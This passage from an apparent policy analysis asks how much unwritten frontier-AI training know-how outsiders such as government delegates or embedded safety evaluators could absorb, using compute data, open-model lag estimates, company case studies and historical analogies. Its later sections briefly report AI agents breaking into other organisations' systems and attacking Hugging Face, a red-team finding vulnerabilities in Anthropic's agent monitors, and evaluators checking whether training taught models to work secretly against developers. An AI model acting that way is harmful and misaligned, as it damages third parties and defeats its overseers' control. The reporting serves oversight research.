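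Across models of all sizes, the company term explains between 14 and 34 per cent of the differences, depending on which models the sample includes. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets, fine-tuning methods and teacher models in this term, as well as engineering skill, so it isn't a measure of tacit knowledge. Microsoft has the largest advantage, getting about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do. But according to Epoch AI, it trained one of its small models, phi-4, partly on text generated by OpenAI's larger GPT-4o. Some of Microsoft's advantage may therefore come from the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, which Mertens and colleagues don't count because they estimate compute from a model's own size and training data.

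The figure for compute could just as easily include the effect of know-how. A company that trains on 5,000 times as much compute also has to keep the chips working and the training loss from diverging. Moonshot had to invent a fix when it moved the Muon optimizer to far larger models. Companies rarely release their failed models, so the data mostly cover teams that already knew how to use their compute. A state that bought the same chips but had no experienced engineers might get much less from them.

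The study also found wide differences between models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, models near the top of a company's range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A company's accumulated know-how can't explain this by itself, because the same company made both. More likely, some models specialise in the skills the test measures, or some experiments worked better than others.

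### Similar scores from very different amounts of compute

Compute explains much less of the difference in capability between rival models of roughly the same date. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how many calculations it took to train some of the models.

| Model | Company | Released | Estimated training calculations | Index score |
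|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek matched Anthropic's score three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Moonshot matched xAI's score half a year later with just over 1 per cent of the compute. Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and its estimates leave out the compute that companies use to generate training text. But even if the figure for Grok 4 is five times too high, xAI used about 17 times as much compute as Moonshot.

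Better methods probably explain a good deal of this. For example, OpenAI taught o1 to reason at length before answering, and o1 got 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the extra training behind this jump took less than a tenth of the compute already used for pretraining, although it is guessing that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. More pretraining with the same compute would have improved the score very little. But engineers can describe reasoning training in a report and write it as code, so OpenAI's method isn't tacit just because OpenAI withheld it.

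These results are consistent with the MIT study. Over several years, compute grew so much that it outweighed every other factor. But when one company has ten times the compute of another, better methods, data and skill can close the gap. The comparison between companies matters more to a government deciding whether to worry about a rival's delegate, because a serious rival starts fairly close behind.

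### The case for experience and judgement

Nathan Lambert is probably the clearest advocate of the view that organisation and experience decide who succeeds. In Interconnects he argues that training teams fail when senior managers impose technical choices that experiments don't support, or when rival groups insist on getting their own work into the final model. A company with these problems can do plenty of good research and still be unable to combine it. He thinks Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have found a way of working that avoids them, and that Google took the longest.

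Habits like these are hard to copy from a document, and some may be collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. But Lambert put his advice into a list, so at least part of it is explicit. He also ranks compute above experience, calling it "still the largest determining factor of success" in the same article. He thinks a company with fewer than 500 high-end chips should probably not try to build a state-of-the-art model with more than seven billion weights.

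Lambert's own work suggests that experience matters most while a method is new. More than twenty people at Ai2 spent about four months in 2024 on Tülu 3, a post-training project, and evaluated about a thousand versions of their models. Lambert thinks that two to four engineers could now apply the same approach, and that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. If these rules of thumb from one practitioner are roughly right, most of a pioneer's effort goes into finding out what works, and the next team can avoid repeating that effort by reading a report.

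However, followers still have a lot to find out. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, which could copy published methods, spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that knowledge leaking from the leaders doesn't remove the cost of research. This may be partly because the leaders withhold their best results, and partly because even a published result needs testing on a new model, as the K2 team found with its batch sizes.

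Epoch also thinks compute helps produce good ideas. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from one of the companies with the most compute, as did reasoning models. Researchers with more chips can test more of their guesses and see which were wrong. If judgement comes from that practice, a regression can't cleanly separate the effect of judgement from the effect of compute.

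### How long followers take

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is a convenient way to measure catching up, because outsiders can run the tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

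The lag in cyber skills is similar, but it is shrinking rather than growing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security problems and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that this result does not extend to other skills or predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

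The measured gap between open and frontier models can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI noted that the model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

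More recently, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by counting the days between each open model's release and the earlier release of the first public closed model with the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

| Who measured | Model | Tests | Lag |
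|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | About 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, from Zhipu | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
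| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Many benchmarks combined | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Many benchmarks combined | 175 days |

#### What a four-month lag is made of

The lag can be longer than the time a follower needs to learn what the leader knows, because it also includes the time needed to train a model. Suppose a closed company releases a model on 1 January. A follower works out the new method in a month, trains for three months and releases its own model on 1 May. The lag is four months, of which learning took one. Another follower already knew the method in December but had so few chips that its run also finished on 1 May. Its lag is also four months, but it spent none of that time learning the method.

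The three-month figure is realistic. Epoch AI uses it as the length of a training run when it argues that followers would trail even if they understood every new method immediately. But Raschka points out that closed companies may have had their models for some time before releasing them, in which case followers would be further behind than the release dates suggest.

Followers are also closer to the frontier than you would expect from their compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch. Compute for frontier pretraining has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about a year and a half behind if only compute mattered. This estimate is crude because total spending is not the same as the size of one training run. But the actual lags are so much shorter that something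 besides compute must be helping followers keep up.

Followers may catch up quickly by using published methods, by learning from researchers who change jobs or gossip, or by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation gives the follower some of the leader's results without the know-how that produced them. So a short lag doesn't prove that the leader's work involved little tacit knowledge, because the follower may have matched the results without acquiring it.

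The lag can also change without any change in know-how. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could soon trail by as much as nine months, up from three to six, because of tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation.

All these estimates describe only the strongest followers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had trained several generations of models before the ones in the table. Companies that tried and gave up don't appear, just as the chronology of bomb tests leaves out governments that abandoned their programmes. The estimates therefore suggest how far a lack of frontier know-how sets back an experienced team, but not how far behind a team would be if it had never trained a large model or had stopped for three years.

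### What happened when companies tried to catch up

#### DeepSeek and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, with open weights and a description of the method. Raschka counts 130 days between the two releases. Several other companies also had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

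DeepSeek's speed is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models depended on know-how found only inside OpenAI. OpenAI may have helped DeepSeek most by showing, with o1, that this kind of training was worth the money. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had shown it was possible. The method also turned out to be fairly simple. R1-Zero, an experimental version, went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

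But DeepSeek already had a strong base model and had developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so its staff may have had most of the necessary judgement before they heard of o1. Many people in the West also suspect that Chinese companies relied on distillation, which several of the companies deny. Epoch doubts that distillation could be the whole explanation, because good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires the model to learn from its own trial and error.

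Something similar happened with a very different system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. They were already experts, but they had no access to DeepMind's engineers.

#### xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a model near the frontier in about two years. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's index in July 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later. This was a remarkable result for a new company, but an expensive one if the compute estimates are right, because xAI used more than seven times as much as OpenAI.

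One interpretation is that xAI used compute to make up for experience it lacked. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which fits this interpretation. But a company with plenty of chips that was eager to catch up might also choose speed over efficiency, whatever its engineers knew. Under both explanations, tacit knowledge seems replaceable, but few states could afford to replace it.

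#### Meta and the Llama models

Meta's case points the other way, because it had more chips than most of its rivals and still fell behind. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning its largest version, Behemoth, in favor of a closed model. Lambert thought Meta had wonderful people and resources but was still looking for a culture that made full use of them.

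Meta then went on what Epoch AI called a "big hiring spree". On 7 April 2026, Epoch wrote that the results were yet to be seen. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released the month before, scored 156.1.

Meta may have lacked know-how and acquired it by hiring people with unwritten experience. But the recruits might instead have brought explicit methods from their old employers, or simply been better researchers. Meta also created a new organisation for them, so the change in management could matter as much as the people. Epoch has no estimate of the compute behind Muse Spark, so outsiders can't rule out a larger training run either.

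### What pay and hiring reveal

The richest AI companies pay "exorbitant amounts" for the best researchers, according to Epoch AI, and often hire them from one another. This would make sense if important know-how existed only in experienced people's heads, but the companies could be paying for something else.

If a company spends $1 billion a year on compute and one researcher's choices make it 2 per cent more productive, she is worth $20 million a year. This is true even if everything she knows is in published papers and she is just quicker to see which ones matter. Her value would double if the company doubled its spending on compute, so rising pay may reflect larger budgets rather than more unpublished knowledge. An employer may also make her an offer partly to keep her from a competitor, in which case it would be paying for knowledge it already had.

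According to Epoch, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are around twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies must be paying most of that premium for talent, since junior researchers have rarely run a frontier training job and have had little chance to acquire know-how.

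Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, reports a much larger pay gap in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, with Chinese laboratories paying roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Her figure and Epoch's probably cover different groups of staff. She also reports that few researchers move. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

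Chinese companies have therefore stayed within months of the frontier without large numbers of people returning from the United States. This counts against the idea that frontier know-how spreads mainly when many staff move. But a few people may be enough to spread it. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned from the United States, and the Glasgow physicists needed only one visitor from Moscow.

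Knowing whether a team's models get worse after particular people leave would be more revealing. But departures usually coincide with other changes, as Meta's recruitment did, and companies don't disclose which projects suffered.

### Will AI systems make the know-how explicit?

Engineers increasingly leave coding and experiments to AI systems, which could make the work depend less on tacit knowledge. When an engineer decides to ignore a loss spike, she may never say or write down why. An AI agent that runs the same job produces a record of its commands and usually some written reasoning. If the company keeps these records, it can search them, copy them and train its next model on them.

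AI systems may also be able to put human judgement into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics tutors. Earlier researchers had built a three-step guide for responding to a pupil's mistake from interviews with four expert tutors. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and a better one from an expert, and asked it to write down how the experts were thinking.

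They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each group a different guide or none, and asked them to respond to pupils' mistakes. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. On a ten-point scale, novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average, and those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 below. Novices with the guide that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations did about as well as the experts, because that guide included something the experts did but had not described in the interviews.

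In the study, novices who had GPT-4o's guide wrote more caring replies than those who had the interview guide, but the replies were not significantly more useful. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, although human tutors rated a sample. A tutor's reply contains the whole decision in a few sentences, while the choice to rescue a flawed training run may depend on dozens of charts and a bug from years ago. A company with good logs has much of that material, but nobody has shown that a model can extract the judgement from it.

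There is some evidence from machine learning itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system that writes working code from a research paper, and they used Collins's three kinds to sort what papers leave out:

- Relational knowledge is whatever the system can recover from the code of related papers.
- Somatic knowledge is what it can recover only by running the program and seeing what goes wrong.
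- Collective knowledge is what it has to infer from many similar projects.

On 40 recent papers, the results of its code came within about 10 per cent of the official versions on average.

That is impressive, but Li and colleagues set an easier problem than the one Collins described. They count knowledge as tacit only if their system could recover it given enough code and feedback, which excludes any knowledge it could never recover. The task was also to reproduce ordinary research papers, so the system could compare its figures with the published ones. Developers training a model better than any that exists have no such figures to check against.

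AI systems can also fail because they lack tacit knowledge. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that didn't have a project's unwritten conventions and confidently submitted well-organised code that failed every test. Like the visitors to laser laboratories, it had no reason to ask because it didn't know what it was missing. *PRAXIS* proposes collecting such conventions during development and showing them to the agent whenever it works on the relevant code. If this works widely, conventions that once took months to pick up can be supplied from a database.

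Judgement about what to try next may be the last kind of tacit knowledge that models acquire. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) accepts that models absorb some tacit knowledge in training but predicts that what they lack will hold them back on frontier tasks. This is more plausible for choosing a research direction than for restarting a failed job. An agent can learn from thousands of restarts, but a company commits to only a few major research directions a year and often can't tell why one succeeded. Better models could still prove the prediction wrong.

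Automation might also make the remaining know-how scarcer. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people learn such work alongside experienced colleagues. Junior engineers will get less of that practice if agents take over the small experiments and night-time repairs. A laboratory could then have less tacit knowledge overall but depend more on the few senior people who still have it.

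When a company turns an engineer's habits into logs, tools or a model, it makes tacit knowledge explicit, but it can still keep that knowledge secret. A visitor would then gain less from talking to the engineer and more from a copy of the files.

### The answer depends on who is catching up

For a company or state with experienced engineers and enough chips, missing tacit knowledge is probably a minor handicap. The measured lags run from about two to eight months, but they also include training time, chip shortages and withheld methods. Missing tacit knowledge alone plausibly accounts for a delay of a few weeks to several months. The delay could be longer for a team without access to publications, hiring and distillation, which may have shortened the measured lags.

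The delay is probably much longer for a team that has the chips but has never trained a large model, and no evidence sets an upper limit. Its length would depend largely on the target. A team reproducing a model from two years ago can rely on published code and a handful of capable people. To reach the current frontier, it would have to develop judgement about problems that nobody has written up yet, while its competitors kept advancing.

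## What can outsiders learn by visiting or working at a site?

A delegate who visits the project's sites might pick up some of the leaders' unwritten know-how and save engineers at home some of the time they would lose without it. How much time probably depends on whether the delegate tours a site for a few hours, inspects it repeatedly or stays for months.

### How the Pentagon ranked contacts with foreigners

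In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a task force how exports affected the American lead in technology. The task force had subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy, ranked 17 ways technology could pass to another country.

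The task force ranked building a complete factory for the buyer first, followed by licences with extensive teaching and then joint ventures. Technical exchange with ongoing contact came fourth, engineering documents seventh and commercial visits twelfth. The task force rated these visits low for three of the four industries and low to medium for the other, but thought they could fill specific gaps in the knowledge of the visitor's country.

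The task force attributed the order to how actively the host helps. In the most effective relationships, the recipient asks for something specific, applies it, learns something new and asks again, usually over several years. The laser builders Collins studied went through the same cycle. The task force added that the recipient needs a clear goal, competent people who will use the knowledge themselves, and suppliers of parts and equipment. Even trade shows and sales literature helped a little, because a country could learn from them which approaches were worth pursuing.

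A governance seat is hard to place in this ranking. Regular briefings are a kind of ongoing contact, which would put the seat near the top. But the task force was thinking of hosts who wanted to raise the recipient's technical ability, which the delegate's hosts want to avoid. The task force thought that detailed know-how was "not likely to be transferred inadvertently", although people could teach it. It did not rank scientific exchanges between governments, which were fairly new, but it wanted officials to watch them closely.

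The ranking is expert opinion, and the task force called it arbitrary. The four subcommittees agreed closely, which reassured the task force, but they had similar members. Most came from companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel, which stood to gain from one of the main conclusions, that selling a finished product gives away little know-how. They had less obvious reason to rank long exchanges above visits, so that part of the ranking is more convincing.

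### When looking counts as exporting

American export law gives more weight to short contacts than the Bucy report did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to send some technology abroad. Under BIS's *Release*, a company can "release" controlled technology or source code by letting a foreigner inspect an item that reveals it or by discussing it with them. BIS treats a demonstration or oral briefing as an export, even inside the United States, if it releases technology to a foreign national. ETSU's *Deemed Exports*, a compliance page from East Tennessee State University, lists laboratory tours and telephone calls among the situations to watch for.

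A host in the United States would therefore have to plan a delegate's visit carefully. If a screen on the route showed controlled source code, letting the delegate read it could require the same permission as sending the code abroad. Walking past a closed cabinet would not require permission, because the rule covers only inspections that reveal something.

An older version of the rule went further. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of American research universities, lists three forms of release. The third was applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" to situations abroad. This came close to regulating tacit knowledge, which engineers take with them when they leave the country. The definition in force in June 2025 no longer included this third form.

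The current definition assumes that someone can identify the technology in what a visitor sees or hears. That assumption holds for source code on a screen but would have failed for the TEA laser, because nobody would have thought to hide the short wire.

The rule also applies whether or not the visitor understood anything. If a retired ambassador and a network engineer see the same controlled equipment, and its layout reveals how it works, the host has made the same release to both, even though only the engineer is likely to be able to use it. This is reasonable in a law, since officials can't reliably test what each visitor is able to absorb. But it means the rule shows what officials wanted to prevent, not how much people actually learn on tours.

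### Inspecting centrifuge plants

Nuclear inspectors are better placed to learn than most people on a tour because they visit repeatedly, know the subject well and arrive with a list of things to check. Some of the plants they inspect use centrifuges to enrich uranium, usually for reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to be sure that such a plant is not secretly making material for weapons, while the owner does not want the agency's inspectors to learn how to build centrifuges.

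Around 1980 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought several countries together to work out how inspectors could check these plants. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues considered an American plant then planned for Portsmouth in a working paper for the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981). They thought inspectors inside the halls could look for altered equipment, undeclared uranium and signs of high enrichment. But access also raised the possibility of "transfer of technology", so they looked for ways to get the same information with fewer visits.

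For radiation monitors fixed in the halls, they described three arrangements:

1. Inspectors install the monitors, or supervise the work, and return to service and check them.
2. Inspectors install the monitors, but plant staff maintain them by swapping sealed parts, and inspectors check them from outside.
3. Plant staff install and maintain the monitors, and inspectors check everything from outside.

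Gordon and colleagues made a similar suggestion for portable instruments. An inspector could wait outside while an employee carried a sealed device around the hall, as long as the inspector could verify where it went and how the employee used it. They warned that this was the most technically difficult option and might not be feasible.

These substitutes did not seem able to replace visual checks of the equipment's layout. An inspector has to look at the pipes and machines to confirm that they match the declared design, but they are what the owner wants to hide. Gordon and colleagues narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes down to ten examples that deserved more study, but had not yet established that any of the ten would work.

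The working paper shows that governments took the risk seriously enough to consider expensive ways to avoid it. It reports no case of an inspector who learned to build a centrifuge by looking at one, but this is only weak reassurance, because a state that had learned something this way would have good reason to hide it.

Some agreements let inspectors learn secrets but include rules meant to control what they do with them. The preamble to a protocol published by the UK government (2024) restates the IAEA's obligation to take every precaution to protect the commercial, technological and industrial secrets it learns. An inspector can follow such a rule without failing the IAEA, which has no enrichment plant that the secrets could improve. A delegate who holds a governance seat in an AI project works for a government that would benefit from the project's secrets, so signing a confidentiality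 agreement would put the delegate's duty to keep them in conflict with the duty to serve that government.

Sealed instruments could also replace some visits to an AI project. Partners who only want to know whether a data centre is running at full power could read a meter. But a delegate who must help decide whether to continue a training run also needs to hear the arguments.

### Touring Toyota and working at NUMMI

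Toyota let rival carmakers tour its plants, but the tours were not enough for General Motors (GM) to adopt its methods. Visitors can easily describe the visible parts of those methods, such as the cord a worker pulls after noticing a fault to call for help and, if necessary, stop the production line. However, workers will pull the cord only if they expect supervisors to help instead of blaming them, and installing the same cord in another plant does not create that expectation.

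GM got a much closer look at Toyota's methods in 1984, when the two companies opened NUMMI, a joint venture in a former GM factory in Fremont, California. The plant used these methods, and GM seconded managers there. The management scholar Andrew Inkpen found that the first managers to return struggled to apply their experience, partly because GM scattered them among plants where few colleagues shared it. GM needed years of secondments and a better way to use returning managers before it absorbed the methods.

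This looks like collective tacit knowledge, which is hard to use away from the community that shares it. A delegate who returned alone to a ministry would have the same problem as GM's first managers, and would have spent much less time on site. However, GM's slow progress may overstate how hard the methods were to learn. Many people at GM had good reasons to prefer the old way of working, so some of the delay may have come from reluctance to change.

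China required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with domestic companies, which also sold cars under their own brands. The economist Jie Bai and colleagues compared detailed quality ratings across many companies to test whether know-how had passed to those domestic brands. Foreign carmakers might have chosen the best domestic companies as partners, so it was not enough to check whether companies with foreign partners made better cars.

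Bai and colleagues compared strengths and weaknesses within each car model. Suppose a joint venture's cars have excellent engines but mediocre interiors. If its Chinese partner's own cars also have better engines than interiors, the partner has probably learned from the joint venture. General competence can't easily explain this, since a company that is good at everything should score well on interiors too. They found such matching patterns between joint ventures and their owners, and between companies located near each other.

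They also found that know-how spread through shared suppliers and workers who changed jobs, and that companies could benefit from either without an ownership link. So the Chinese partners did learn something from the joint ventures, but part of the spread of know-how through the industry had little to do with ownership. The study also does not show what a board seat alone is worth, because the owners of a joint venture had far more contact with it than its board meetings provided.

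### What a data centre shows

A data centre is the part of an AI project that most resembles a factory. A specialist walking through one could learn a good deal about its hardware. The table lists the main clues visible on an ordinary tour if the host leaves everything uncovered.

| What a visitor could see | What a specialist might infer | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Halls, transformers and power lines | Roughly how many chips the site can run | How many of them the project uses for one training run |
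| Pipes, pumps and cooling equipment | How much heat the chips give off and how tightly builders packed them | How the software keeps the load steady |
| Cables and switches | Which groups of chips can exchange data quickly | How engineers divide the model among the chips |
| Technicians and spare parts | How often hardware fails and how fast staff replace it | How engineers notice a fault that does not stop the run |

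A site's size is probably the easiest thing to estimate. If a data centre draws 150 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site has about 100,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the software keeps it usefully busy 40 per cent of the time, a 90-day training run could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations.

A rival's intelligence service could use that figure to judge how ambitious the next model is. It is less useful to the rival's engineers, because knowing that a competitor has 100,000 chips does not give them chips of their own. Outsiders can also make parts of the estimate without a tour, since large buildings and power lines are visible from outside the fence.

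A rival could learn more from the cables and cooling. A visiting delegate might copy a layout that works, as the laser builders did. Repeated visits would also show what had changed. If technicians had replaced all the switches in one hall since the previous visit, the delegate could guess that the old ones had caused trouble and advise engineers at home not to buy that kind. Such hints might save the rival a few months, but they would help it build data centres, not train models.

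A delegate would see few signs in the building of the choices that Hugging Face and Marin found difficult. The data mixture, the training settings and the results of small experiments are all in files. The engineers who make these choices often work elsewhere and run the job over a network, so a delegate could tour the whole building without meeting anyone who knows why the team restarted its last run.

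Visitors might therefore learn more in the engineers' office, though a few hours there would probably not be enough. Engineers might take ten minutes on a Tuesday night to decide to ignore a loss spike. A visitor on a scheduled tour would very likely miss this, and a host could easily postpone the tour if something went wrong. Someone who worked in the office for four months would have a good chance of watching several such decisions and finding out later which were right.

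### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders have begun to work inside AI companies for that long. In September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts examine their safety practices from within. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models.

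#### What shorter visits had achieved

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in March 2026 that the work had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. An experienced visitor who can test a system may therefore learn something the host does not know. A delegate who only listened to a briefing would have heard what Anthropic's staff already believed about the systems.

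The summer's investigation at OpenAI was more like a series of inspections. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went there to find out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They planned for two days but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reports that they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Without the earlier visits, they might not have known what to ask for.

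Six days was still very little time for the amount of material. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or hard to understand. The researchers were specialists with access to internal records, whereas a delegate would lack that access and, in most cases, the training to interpret the records.

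#### The terms at each company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, although Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of its models' design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

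OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that, depending on the assessment, it would give them model checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documents, and let them talk to researchers. But each agreement covers a narrower task than METR's work at Anthropic, and OpenAI keeps more control over whom the evaluators meet.

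| Evaluator and host | What the evaluators can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Office space, company hardware and internal tools | Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information from published reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people for four months) | Selected models, training data, records of interventions in training and some researchers | OpenAI chooses the researchers and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property |
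| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Selected models, tests of their behaviour and some researchers | OpenAI approves the models, documents and people in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools to monitor and debug training runs from inside the model | The public description of its access is vague |

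In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI has not kept its promise to give evaluators employee-level access. He points out that they cannot read Slack, its internal chat service. They may also miss tacit knowledge as a result, because engineers are more likely to discuss a strange loss curve in chat than in a formal document.

#### What the evaluators could absorb

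Apollo's access brings its evaluators close to the judgement that is hardest to learn from published reports. A record of interventions shows that engineers stopped a run or changed its settings, but a researcher who was there can explain what worried them and which other remedies they considered. Four months should also be long enough for the evaluators to guess what the engineers will do next, check their guesses and ask about the ones they got wrong.

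Goodfire may get closer still, because its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs. They resemble secondees more than inspectors because this is technical work on the project. The sapphire physicists learned most when they worked beside their visitor on the same crystal, and people who fix a fault together have the same chance to learn from each other.

The purpose of the evaluators' work makes this kind of learning less likely. Apollo wants to know whether training has taught a model to work secretly against its developers. Its staff will look for signs of deception in the records, and may overlook a change that made the run 5 per cent cheaper. Collins called this mismatched salience. But an evaluator who had trained large models before might notice both.

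Learning also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they could discourage others from speaking openly. The Soviet advisers in China became cautious when nobody told them what they could disclose. If OpenAI's staff do the same, its evaluators could spend months in the building and hear little that isn't in the documents.

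#### What stops them from taking it elsewhere

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having employees watch the embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Supervision might prevent someone from copying a file, but it would also give the evaluator an employee to talk to all day. The ban would still let an evaluator move to a second company after finishing at the first.

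METR has agreements with both companies, so its internal rules matter too. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few of its staff may know. The policy is mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems. If METR keeps its two teams apart, neither has to ignore what it knows about the other company. Separation works less well for habits of judgement, which people may use without remembering where they picked them up.

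Most of the other rules concern publication. For example, Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may prevent errors as well as leaks. But it would not stop a delegate from passing on what they had learned, because the delegate would report privately to a government.

Nobody has yet shown that an embedded evaluator passed know-how to a competitor. The arrangements are only weeks old, so this lack of evidence is a poor guide to what will happen over several years. The evaluators see code, training data and internal records that the delegate's partners would withhold, so if a competitor did gain from their work, it would be hard to tell whether the useful part came from conversations or from files.

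Evaluators also have a strong reason to be discreet, because a company can refuse to invite them back. METR and Redwood said that when they decided what to include in their report on OpenAI, they took care not to deter companies from allowing such investigations. A delegate whose seat is guaranteed by treaty has less to fear. The partners could make briefings vaguer or tours shorter if they suspected a leak, but expelling the delegate might release the rival from its promise to stop frontier development.

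## What can board members and briefed officials learn without seeing documents?

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can read internal records and ask staff about them, but a delegate whose partners withhold the records has to rely on what people say in briefings and board meetings. A board makes a project's biggest decisions, so the delegate would hear a lot about what the project is doing. It is less clear how much of this would help engineers at home.

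### What comes up at a board meeting

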